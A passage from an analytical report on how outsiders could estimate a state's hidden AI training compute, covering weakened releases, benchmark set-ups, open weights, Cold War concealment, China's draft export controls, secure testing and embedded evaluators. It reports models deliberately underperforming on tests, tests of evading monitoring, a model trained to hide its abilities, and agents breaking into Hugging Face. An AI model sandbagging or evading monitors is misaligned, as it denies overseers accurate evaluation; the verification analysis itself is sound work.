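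Researchers have also shown that a model can deliberately underperform in tests, and detection is not reliable.

### Stronger versions for selected users

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, gives some idea of how often the version available to testers depends on who and where they are. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The EU got 11% of them later than the United States or not at all, and the UK 7%. Regulation, mostly of personal data, was probably the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases.

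Such delays have become rarer. The study found none for models generally released in the first five months of 2026, but it found several that went only to selected organisations, including GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind. It also records that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, so a government can cut off foreign testers even when the company wants to serve them.

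Testers can miss the best available model if they check only one way of accessing it. Claude 3 Opus ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 71 days during which Europeans could not use it in Anthropic's web app, although developers in Europe could use it through the programming interface the whole time.

GovAI's researchers could count these gaps because the missing models were sold openly in America. If a state offered foreigners a weaker version than its own citizens got, someone could discover this by the same kind of comparison. Outsiders can't make that comparison if only a ministry has the better version.

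The French company Mistral used a similar scheme for Mistral Large 4, which it previewed on 6 October 2026. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* describes a public service that blocked malicious requests and a private one where security firms and state authorities could test the model's hacking skills more deeply. Mistral has since published the weights, but news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that selected partners still get a specialised variant.

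### How far a score depends on the set-up

Even a model with no filters can look much weaker than it is if the tester runs it badly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gave two results for Astra on the same day, 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in a set-up that used OpenAI's own way of managing long conversations.

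The two set-ups differ in what Astra retains from one move to the next. The standard one keeps only the notes Astra writes, while the other keeps Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

OpenAI had already found how much this matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's set-up discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra found the same effect.

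Astra's score also depended on how much reasoning it used. In the standard set-up, it scored 17.5% on the low setting, 62.7% on the highest, and 35.2% with reasoning off. With OpenAI's memory features, the setting made little difference, and Astra scored at least 96.7% on every one. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, less than the run that scored 62.7%, which cost about $26,000.

Testers therefore can't easily tell when they have drawn out everything a model can do. When AISI tested models in a simulated attack on a company network, they kept making progress as their budget rose to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. On ExploitBench, by contrast, Mythos 5's average rose only from 10.44 to 10.75 steps out of 16 when Anthropic's testing software told it to keep trying whenever it gave up early.

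Suppose someone estimated Astra's training compute from its ARC-AGI-3 score alone. Nobody has published a curve relating this test to compute, so this example uses an invented one, in which compute is proportional to the ratio of points scored to points missed.

| Set-up | Score | Scored ÷ missed | Estimated compute (standard at highest setting = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, low reasoning | 17.5% | 0.21 | 0.13 |
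| Standard, highest reasoning | 62.7% | 1.7 | 1 |
| OpenAI's memory features, highest reasoning | 98.6% | 70 | 42 |
| OpenAI's memory features, high reasoning | 99.9% | 999 | about 600 |

Every row describes the same trained model. The last two figures are so large partly because the scores are close to the ceiling. But even the first two rows, well away from the ceiling, differ eightfold.

A poor set-up makes the minimum too low, but the minimum is always still true, as with any weakened release. The minimum can come out far too high, however, if testers place the boundary using models in the standard set-up and then run the suspected model with its owner's best features.

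Journalists made that mistake with Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up, and notes that the site's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the invented curve, this mismatched comparison would give Astra about 12,000 times Sol's compute. The fair comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, would give about 20 times.

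An inspectorate could do a milder version of this without noticing. It would naturally put the most effort into testing the model it suspected, perhaps for months, and take the scores of other models from published tables. Those reference models would then look weaker than they are, and the state would seem to have needed more compute than it did. To avoid this, the inspectorate would have to test the reference models as thoroughly as the suspect.

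### What open weights give away

A state that offers its model only as a remote service controls most of these conditions. Outsiders may not even know how large the model is. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture and training data of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Fable's fallback also shows that two models can answer under one name.

With open weights, testers control the conditions and can run the model without the owner's external filters. But the download still includes any refusals that the owner trained into the model. Mistral, for example, says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests.

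Outsiders can also count the parameters. Large 4 has about a trillion, divided into many specialised parts of which only a few work on each token. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, put the active ones at 49 billion. The weights don't record how many tokens Mistral trained it on. Assuming 20 trillion, the rule of thumb gives

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

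With 40 trillion tokens, the estimate doubles to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The documentation from Mistral (2026) now gives 52 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion, which raises the first estimate only to 6.2 × 10²⁴. Outsiders therefore know the number of active parameters to within a few per cent but have to guess the number of tokens.

The guess can determine whether a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, which sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. With 49 billion active parameters, Large 4 would exceed that threshold if it were trained beyond 34 trillion tokens. As news.at points out, Mistral's documents don't include the model's classification, and downloading the model doesn't help anyone work it out.

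There is a second route to the same number, through the chips. Franzen reports that Mistral trained the model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. If each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run achieved 30% of that for 60 days, the total is

4,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.3 × (5.2 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That would be enough for about 53 trillion tokens. Either the 20 trillion figure is too low, the chips ran well below 30% of their peak, or the two months included other work. The number of chips and the length of the run are Mistral's own claims. In a dispute over an agreement, the state would declare these figures, so testers could check them for contradictions but not use them as independent evidence.

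### Bringing out more by further training

Open weights also let outsiders train a model further. Mistral's own work gives an idea of how much difference a few weeks of training can make. It kept training Large 4 between the preview and the open release on 29 October, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%. Artificial Analysis had measured the preview at 27%, so the low starting score was real. On the hacking test that Astra refused, however, Large 4's score fell from 82% to 79%.

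A tester who suspects a weakened release wants to recover ability the model already has, whereas Mistral was adding ability. The nearest measured result comes from Anthropic. Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview on two tests of how well a model can evade monitoring, but it came close to the older model's ordinary level when Anthropic improved the instructions automatically or trained it on successful examples.

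A low score can rise considerably with some extra work. But nobody had deliberately suppressed this ability, and the company was working on its own model. A state that weakened a release on purpose might have made the missing ability harder to restore.

Retraining also makes the compute estimate less reliable, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers may improve through distillation rather than by recovering suppressed ability. A fairer test gives the state's model and the reference models the same small amount of extra training. If the state's model improves much more than the others, that is a reason to suspect that its owner suppressed some of its ability.

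### The smaller sibling

None of this helps if the released model is small but performs at its full ability. Z.ai publishes both GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Tom's Hardware reports that the large model uses 40 billion parameters on each token and scores 45 on Artificial Analysis's general index, while the small one uses 18 billion and scores 42. If Z.ai trained both on the same amount of text, the small model took 45% as much compute. If the company had released only the small model, outsiders would have underestimated the compute used for its largest training run by more than half, and a score of 42 would have given them no reason to suspect anything.

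Price is an unreliable guide to a model's size. The large model costs $2.01 per task on the index and the small one $0.25, but Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which uses 42 billion parameters on each token, costs only $0.13. A buyer who judged size by price would take it for the smallest of the three.

Z.ai has a commercial reason to publish the large model as well as the small one, because some customers want the extra ability. A state that published only the small model could give inspectors the weights and truthfully answer every question about them without ever mentioning that a larger model existed.

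## Whether a state would rather hide or show its strongest model

A state can hide a larger model without lying by publishing only a smaller one. Whether it would want to depends on how much it gains from a reputation for strength and what it loses once rivals know about the larger model. Historians and political scientists have studied this choice for submarines, bombers and stealth aircraft. Governments have also begun to decide who may use the strongest AI models, though mostly for reasons unrelated to any limit on training.

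### When states show a secret weapon

Unlike a new tank, some capabilities stop working once the enemy learns of them, because they exploit a weakness that the enemy could fix. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities and mention alleged American methods for disabling North Korean missiles by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea knew which weaknesses these methods exploit, it could fix them.

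Such a capability is hard to use for deterrence. If the state keeps it secret, it will not deter rivals. If the state merely claims to have it, rivals will probably be sceptical, and if the state demonstrates it, they may learn enough to defend themselves.

Scholars had mostly concluded from this that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long disagree, at least for long peacetime competitions, in their 2020 *International Security* article *Conceal or Reveal?* They expect the choice to depend on whether the state has other ways of doing the same thing and how easily the rival could respond. As Long explains in the journal's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a state can readily show a capability that it could replace and that rivals would need years to counter, but it will guard one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter.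 The other combinations are harder to predict.

The United States at first hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines, and later showed it. In the 1960s, tracking gave the Americans a warning of major war that they could hardly get any other way, and they expected the Soviets to counter it quickly if they learned of it. So they kept it secret, until a spy ring in the US Navy gave it away. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay close to home. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of the ability and was confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines. American admirals then discussed tracking openly, even before Congress, to discourage the Soviets from competing.

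Long thinks that revealing a capability is less useful in a crisis. The rival may back down, fix the weakness and raise the same dispute two years later. In a war, a state will simply use what it has.

A strong AI model is more like the tank, because it can still write excellent software after rivals learn of its ability. But the flaws it finds in foreign computer systems are clandestine capabilities in the strict sense, because a defender who learns of a flaw may be able to fix it within days. The table extends Green and Long's scheme to AI.

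| | Rivals could respond quickly | Rivals could respond only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no substitute | Hide: a secret data centre that breaks an agreement | Unclear: the state's only top model, which rivals would need years to match |
| The state has substitutes | Unclear: one software flaw out of hundreds | Show: one strong model among several |

The data centre belongs in the first cell because inspectors could close it as soon as they found it. Closing it would make the hidden chips useless to the state but leave the trained model intact. A cheating state might therefore be happy for others to know what its model can do, as long as they couldn't work out how much computing power was used to train it.

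States have managed something similar with weapons. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft existed while feeding them false details about how they worked. Green and Long cite a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), reviewing their article in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach. A navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding its missile's technical data.

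By default, an online AI service shows users what a model can do but not its size or training methods. Under an agreement, however, testers would calculate compute from what the model can do. To conceal its compute, the state would have to hide some of the model's ability or persuade the testers that it had found better training methods.

Showing a model can also help rivals catch up. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange about Green and Long's article, discusses the risk that technology spreads. With AI, this can happen quickly through distillation.

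### The bomber gap

States sometimes show more than they have. The Soviet Union apparently flew the same 10 Bison bombers around the reviewing stand in different formations at a 1955 air display, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of American intelligence on Soviet strategy. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since some of an air force's aircraft are always out of service, analysts assumed the Soviets could have up to 40.

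Accounts of the display differ. Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, counts 29 aircraft in three groups and dates the event to July, while the CIA's history gives both May and July. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) reports that ten bombers of two types flew past six times. In all three accounts, the Soviets had only about ten of the bombers they were showing off.

The United States then overestimated Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957, a mistake now known as the bomber gap. The display was only part of the cause. American supporters of air power had been calling for more bombers since the 1940s. An official estimate of March 1956, reprinted in the CIA's history, assumed that Soviet leaders would put substantial effort into long-range bombers, but said the evidence was incomplete. They turned to missiles instead and built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. An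 American estimate from 1954, before the display, had projected about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959, which was not far off.

Ten aircraft flew, so the Soviet force had at least ten. Observers counted them twice and wrongly raised that minimum to 20, and the allowance for aircraft out of service then doubled the error. Testers of AI models could also double-count if a state offered one model under two names and they added the compute for each.

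A state could also make its model seem stronger than it is, even if testers measure the public service's performance correctly. The service might secretly forward hard questions to a stronger foreign model and return the answers as its own. If the service is slow enough, human experts might correct the answers before they are sent. Neither trick works when testers run open weights on their own machines.

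For this reason, outsiders need to control the conditions of a test before they base a minimum estimate on it. A demonstration in which the owner picks the tasks is no better evidence than an announcement. The spectators in 1955 saw real bombers, but they could not read the serial numbers to check whether the same planes were flying past more than once.

The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* explains that each intelligence estimate rests on its own evidence, so analysts have to examine each one separately and ask how an opponent could have misled them. They did this for five subjects, including heavy bombers. An inspectorate could do the same with every minimum it calculates, since faking a result from a remote service requires different methods from faking one from open weights.

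Mihalka thinks the fly-past fit a pattern in which the Soviets exaggerated their strength while they were weak and pretended to have only parity once they were strong. He has little direct evidence that this was a deliberate plan and infers it mainly from the difference between Soviet forces and Soviet claims. If the pattern carried over to AI, a state that boasted about its models would probably be behind, while a state whose secret program was in the lead would try to look average.

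Boasting has its own risks. In the late 1930s, inflated figures for German forces were pushing Britain to rearm, so Germany began to suggest that it was only keeping pace with the British. Under an agreement on AI, a state that claimed a model far beyond its declared compute would invite an inspection, which should make bluffs less common than they were in the 1950s. Bluffing might still appeal to a state that wants its rivals to waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes disclosures meant to provoke competitors into spending on defences against a capability they only partly understand.

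### China's draft export controls

China is the most important recent case of a government reconsidering what foreigners may see of its AI models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other large companies about possibly restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. China proposed controls three months later, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions the talks in its report on them. The known cases of withheld models are all American, but the mention of unreleased models suggests that the Chinese companies also had some or expected to have them soon. It doesn't indicate how strong those models were.

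On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to a list of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover, for example, tools that write malicious software and models trained on what the government classes as "core data".

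The rules on large models matter most for estimating compute. ChinaTalk (2026), a publication on Chinese technology and policy, explains that exporters would need a licence for a model's weights, source code, design and training methods if the model meets any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top 10 in public evaluations of overall ability, specialised skills, usage, safety, training efficiency or the like.

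According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the size test applies to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat using such data as a separate ground for requiring a licence.

No released Chinese model seems to meet the compute test yet. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimates, which put the largest at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit. Four Chinese models already exceed the size limit, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The second one's name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which it uses 95 billion on each token. By the rule of thumb for training compute, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only after

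10²⁶ / (6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁴ tokens

or 175 trillion. With 30 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, it would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

ChinaTalk points out that companies could avoid the size limit by building models just below it. Such models could still take as much compute to train, or more. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters that used 190 billion of them on each token would take about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the same 30 trillion tokens, twice as much as the larger model. Outsiders who judged compute by total size would rank the two in the wrong order.

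The ranking test gives companies a different reason to show less. A developer could keep a model out of public evaluations, or publish its weights only after enough competitors had overtaken it. But a top-10 place on a single narrow measure may be enough to require a licence, and the draft names no ranking body, so companies would find it hard to be sure they didn't need one.

### How much the Chinese rules would hide

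The draft would still let foreigners use even the strongest Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Companies would need permission to hand over the technology or run a covered model on servers abroad, but the ministry promises simpler procedures for open-source releases and for Chinese companies that operate their own computing centres overseas. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a defence of the rules in a state-run newspaper, says open-source exporters would in effect get approval as soon as they file.

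If approval really is automatic, foreign testers may lose very little. If officials start refusing licences for the best models, companies will probably offer those models as online services instead of releasing their weights. The minimum that testers calculate would then be less reliable, even though the companies had hidden nothing about the models' ability.

The draft rules exempt technology that is already public, so ChinaTalk expects companies to have an incentive to publish models above the limits before the rules become final. A rush of releases in late 2026 would then be weak evidence of how open Chinese companies will be later.

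One part has applied since 16 October. Until the new list takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry, which is not the same as getting a licence, before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to foreigners or let its owner come under foreign control. ChinaTalk has found no earlier revision of the list with such an interim system and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to restrict. The form also covers exports without a contract, which might include publishing weights. A month later, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Akin, still said it was unsettled which activities companies have to register.

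The consultation closed on 15 November. China had apparently not adopted the changes by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal.

### The motives behind the controls

The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk reads several of the rules, including those on frontier models, as mainly meant to protect intellectual property. It also notes that China has used the same list in recent years to gain leverage from technologies whose world production it dominates, such as rare earth processing. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times, points out that the draft targets industries in which China has a growing edge. He takes this as a signal that Beijing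 won't stand still just because its relations with the West are steadier.

None of these motives requires China to conceal how good its models are. A government that wants to sell AI services abroad, or impress other countries, has reason to let foreigners test its best models. The exemption for online services fits this well. The limits on foreign access discussed in July would make it harder to judge a program by its models, because they would hide ability as well as technology. The October draft doesn't go that far, but it doesn't rule out separate limits later.

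In the United States, export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos despite the commercial case for release. Google gave the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, but the public still got the model soon afterwards.

These controls concern who may use a model and what they might do with it. A government could restrict a model for these reasons while complying with a limit on training compute, so an agreement's members couldn't treat a restriction on foreign access as a sign of cheating. But restrictions would make cheating easier to disguise, because a state that hid a model to conceal a forbidden training run could claim it was worried about hackers.

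Withdrawing a model also hides less than never releasing it. Once outsiders have tested a model, the minimum compute they calculated from it remains valid after the owner withdraws it. A state that wants to conceal its compute has to keep the model from foreign testers from the start.

### Why a cheating state would still show something

Green and Long's cases mostly involve weapons that the state was allowed to have. If a strong model breaks an agreement, the state has another reason to hide it, because showing it would reveal the violation. Mihalka makes a related point about arms control. A state that quietly improves an air-defence system until it can also stop missiles is deceiving others only if an agreement bans such upgrades.

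A simple formula includes this extra cost. Let G be the influence a state gains by showing its best model, V the value it loses if rivals respond in time, and r the probability that they do. Let D be the cost of being caught in a violation, and p the probability that the display leads to that. The net value of showing the model is then

G − r × V − p × D

For a state that complies, the last term is close to zero. The other numbers, all invented, are G = 10, V = 10, r = 0.3, D = 30 and, for a state that cheats, p = 0.5. Either state could instead show a weaker model that fits its declaration, which brings 5 units of influence without any loss.

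| What the state shows | Value if it complies | Value if it cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Its best model | 7 | −8 |
| A weaker model that fits the declaration | 5 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

A complying state does best by showing its strongest model and worst by showing nothing. A cheating state does best by showing its weaker model, and showing nothing is its second-best choice. A decent public model is therefore no evidence that a state has nothing better.

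Whether the cheating state shows its best model also depends on the size of the violation. With these numbers, it would show the model if it thought the chance of detection was below about 7%. It might well think so if its hidden run was only two or three times as large as it declared, because testers who disagree about the pace of algorithmic progress couldn't prove a gap that small. A state that had exceeded its declaration a hundredfold would be much more likely to keep the model hidden. Tests of released models would therefore tend to miss small violations because of measurement error and large ones because the state never releases the model.

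They would still reduce what the cheating state gains from its best model. In the example, it gives up 2 of the 7 units it would gain if it could show that model safely. For a state that mainly wants prestige or customers, such a loss could make a forbidden model hardly worth training. A state that wants the model for espionage or weapons research would lose little.

A cheating state might also reveal its model later, once it no longer feared the consequences. If the model gave it a lead that rivals would need years to close, it could announce this to intimidate them. The agreement's members would then have strong evidence of a violation, but too late to prevent it.

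### Traces that a model leaves in use

A state benefits from a hidden model only if it uses it, and using the model can reveal it. The risk of exposure depends on what the state uses the model for.

Cyberattacks are the use most likely to reveal a hidden model, because they take place on the victim's machines. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the break-in by OpenAI's agents without being told. Defenders might recognise a capable AI system by the speed of an attack or the number of new flaws it exploits at once. To avoid this, a state could use the model only to find flaws and have people carry out the attacks, which would then be slower and look more ordinary.

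A state's strongest model is hard to hide if it is widely used in industry. A model that improves factories or designs medicines across a whole economy needs thousands of users and a lot of chips to serve them. Many of those users would notice that it was better than anything on sale. The state could limit the model to a few trusted institutes, but it would then lose most of the economic benefit.

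A hidden model is hardest to detect when the state uses it for research. The state might make surprisingly quick progress in materials or missile design, and foreign analysts might notice only years later, when the products appeared. If it used the model only to develop better AI, there might be no outside product until it trained a successor.

Some military uses also leave nothing for the other side to find. The United States tracked Soviet submarines in the 1960s, and the Soviets learned of it only through spies. If a state used a model to sort intercepted messages or plan operations, foreign governments would likewise have to learn of it from an agent or a defector.

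Secrecy makes even these uses less effective. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform worse than expected in combat if its crews could never practise with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long report that the US military restricts knowledge of its most secret programs so tightly that officers in classified war games may have to take the programs' existence on trust. One participant called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Officials who have never heard of a hidden model can't include it in their plans, but each additional person who is told about it could reveal it.

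Governments sometimes reveal a secret on purpose when they can gain enough from it. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Green and Long note that the interception method was useful but hardly unique, and that Soviet air-defence forces were unlikely to change their procedures quickly. A government with a hidden AI model could be similarly tempted to reveal it, for instance if only the model's work could prove that a rival had broken an agreement.

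Traces are much harder than test results to turn into an estimate of compute. A sophisticated cyberattack could come from a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in a hidden data centre, a foreign model whose safeguards the attackers bypassed, or skilled people using ordinary tools. Investigators who found such an attack would have grounds to ask for an inspection, but no test score from which to calculate the minimum compute used.

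## Whether inspectors could test the models that stay inside

If inspectors could test the models a state keeps to itself, they could calculate a minimum for its computing power from its best model rather than its best public one. With access to the training records as well, they could look up how much compute a run took. Three main ideas exist for giving outsiders such access: secure tests of declared models, evaluators who work inside the developer, and publication of the developer's own measurements. Companies have tried a version of each, always voluntarily.

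### Testing a model without seeing it

A state is unlikely to give foreign inspectors a model's weights, because a rival that obtained them would have the model without paying to train it. The inspectors also have reason to keep their tests secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that an owner who knows the questions can train its model to pass.

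Scher and Thiergart's answer, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data from the other. Nvidia's recent AI chips support a version called confidential computing. A test could go like this:

1. When a training run ends, or when staff start using the model, the chips calculate a fingerprint of its weights and code and pass it to the inspectors. A model with a trillion parameters fills about two terabytes, but its fingerprint can be as short as 32 bytes. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from it.
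2. Both sides read the testing program and approve it.
3. The owner loads the model into the protected area, which calculates the fingerprint again. If the two don't match, the test stops.
4. The inspectors load their questions in encrypted form.
5. The program puts the questions to the model and releases only what both sides agreed to, such as a score.

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal, comparing the model under test with the one in training or use could catch an owner who substitutes a weaker model. Without that comparison, inspectors, like users of an online service, couldn't tell which model had answered them.

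However, a matching fingerprint would not prove that inspectors had tested the final model. A state could record a fingerprint 60% of the way through a training run, let inspectors test that version, and then continue training. To rule this out, inspectors would need fingerprints from the whole run and evidence of what the chips did afterwards.

Scher and Thiergart separately propose checking the chips. Each data centre would log what its chips do, and inspectors would re-run a sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust. They would then add up the unexplained chip-hours. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, and inspectors can account for 95% of their time over 90 days. That leaves about 1.1 million chip-hours, enough for roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% of peak speed. This is the maximum for hidden training at that site, and inspectors can calculate it without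 testing any model.

Both proposals need secure hardware, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-funded state. A secure chip signs its reports with a private key stored inside it. MIRI warns that an attacker could extract the key from a chip that reports its location and make the chip seem to be somewhere else. A state could also use an extracted key to sign a false report about which model it had tested. The state would have the chip in its own building and as much time as it wanted to take the chip apart.

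Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A state would record fingerprints of its work while doing it, and later bring the matching data to the centre for checking. The drawback is that the state must take its most valuable files into a building its rival helps to run.

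The exchange already works between friendly parties. OpenMined, a non-profit, ran a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties could inspect the code together and then run it on private data from several organisations. Because they were cooperating, the demonstration provides little evidence about how a hostile state could cheat without being caught.

Secure hardware also can't make up for poor test questions or too little elicitation. MIRI thinks that in 2026 models are improving faster than evaluators can learn to test them, though evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed development. If a state trained a model to hide its abilities, that model would still pass the fingerprint check, because it would be the genuine one.

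### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone working inside a developer can notice things that no test would reveal, such as staff using a model missing from the official list. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

The terms soon became contentious. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express based on unnamed sources, reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies reportedly feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors, and discussed measures including having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this didn't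 accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access and says METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those at the higher two levels can publish without permission, but Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluators may criticise in public. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table shows what the main arrangements allow.

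| Evaluator | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected unreleased models, saved stages of training and training data | OpenAI may withhold information and chooses which staff they talk to |
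| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models while they are training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

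Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for keeping control over people and access, in many cases including the members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but others have made the same complaint. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, calls the evaluators credible and is glad that OpenAI let them in, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

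Anthropic's restriction matters most for estimating compute. If "model architecture" includes the number of parameters, METR's embedded staff lack one of the two numbers in the rule of thumb for training compute. Evaluators could still learn the total from records of chip use, if they are allowed to see them. METR's earlier, separate 11-week investigation of Anthropic included data on compute, according to Infobae.

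That investigation also produced the best evidence so far that looking inside a company reveals more than its reports alone. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

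Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up. The second reason would apply even more strongly between states, because the records that prove how much compute a training run used may also reveal how to train a better model with less.

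Inspectors would also need enough time to use their access. When METR and another non-profit investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, three researchers had six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones. Inspectors at a state laboratory could face the same problem, and the state could make it worse by giving them far more records than they can read.

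These arrangements carry over only partly to states. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, some of which have business ties to them. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An agreement's members would not accept inspectors hired by the suspected state. If companies adopted the rule against working in two places at once, a team that inspects every member would also break it. And a ministry has more reason than a company to fear that an inspector is a spy.

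In September the companies also signed an accord at the White House that commits them to outside auditors. The accord might get more evaluators into American companies, but it is between those companies and their own government. Inspections between rival states would need a treaty that specifies who chooses the inspectors, what they may take away, and what happens if a state refuses them entry.

### Publishing how well a model predicts

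The easiest form of access is for the owner to publish a measurement. OpenAI did this in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Perplexity and Intelligence* measures how well the company's models predict text, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model.

During pre-training, a language model repeatedly guesses the next token and gives each possible token a probability. To measure how well it does, testers take a text it hasn't seen and look up the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

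log loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log loss)

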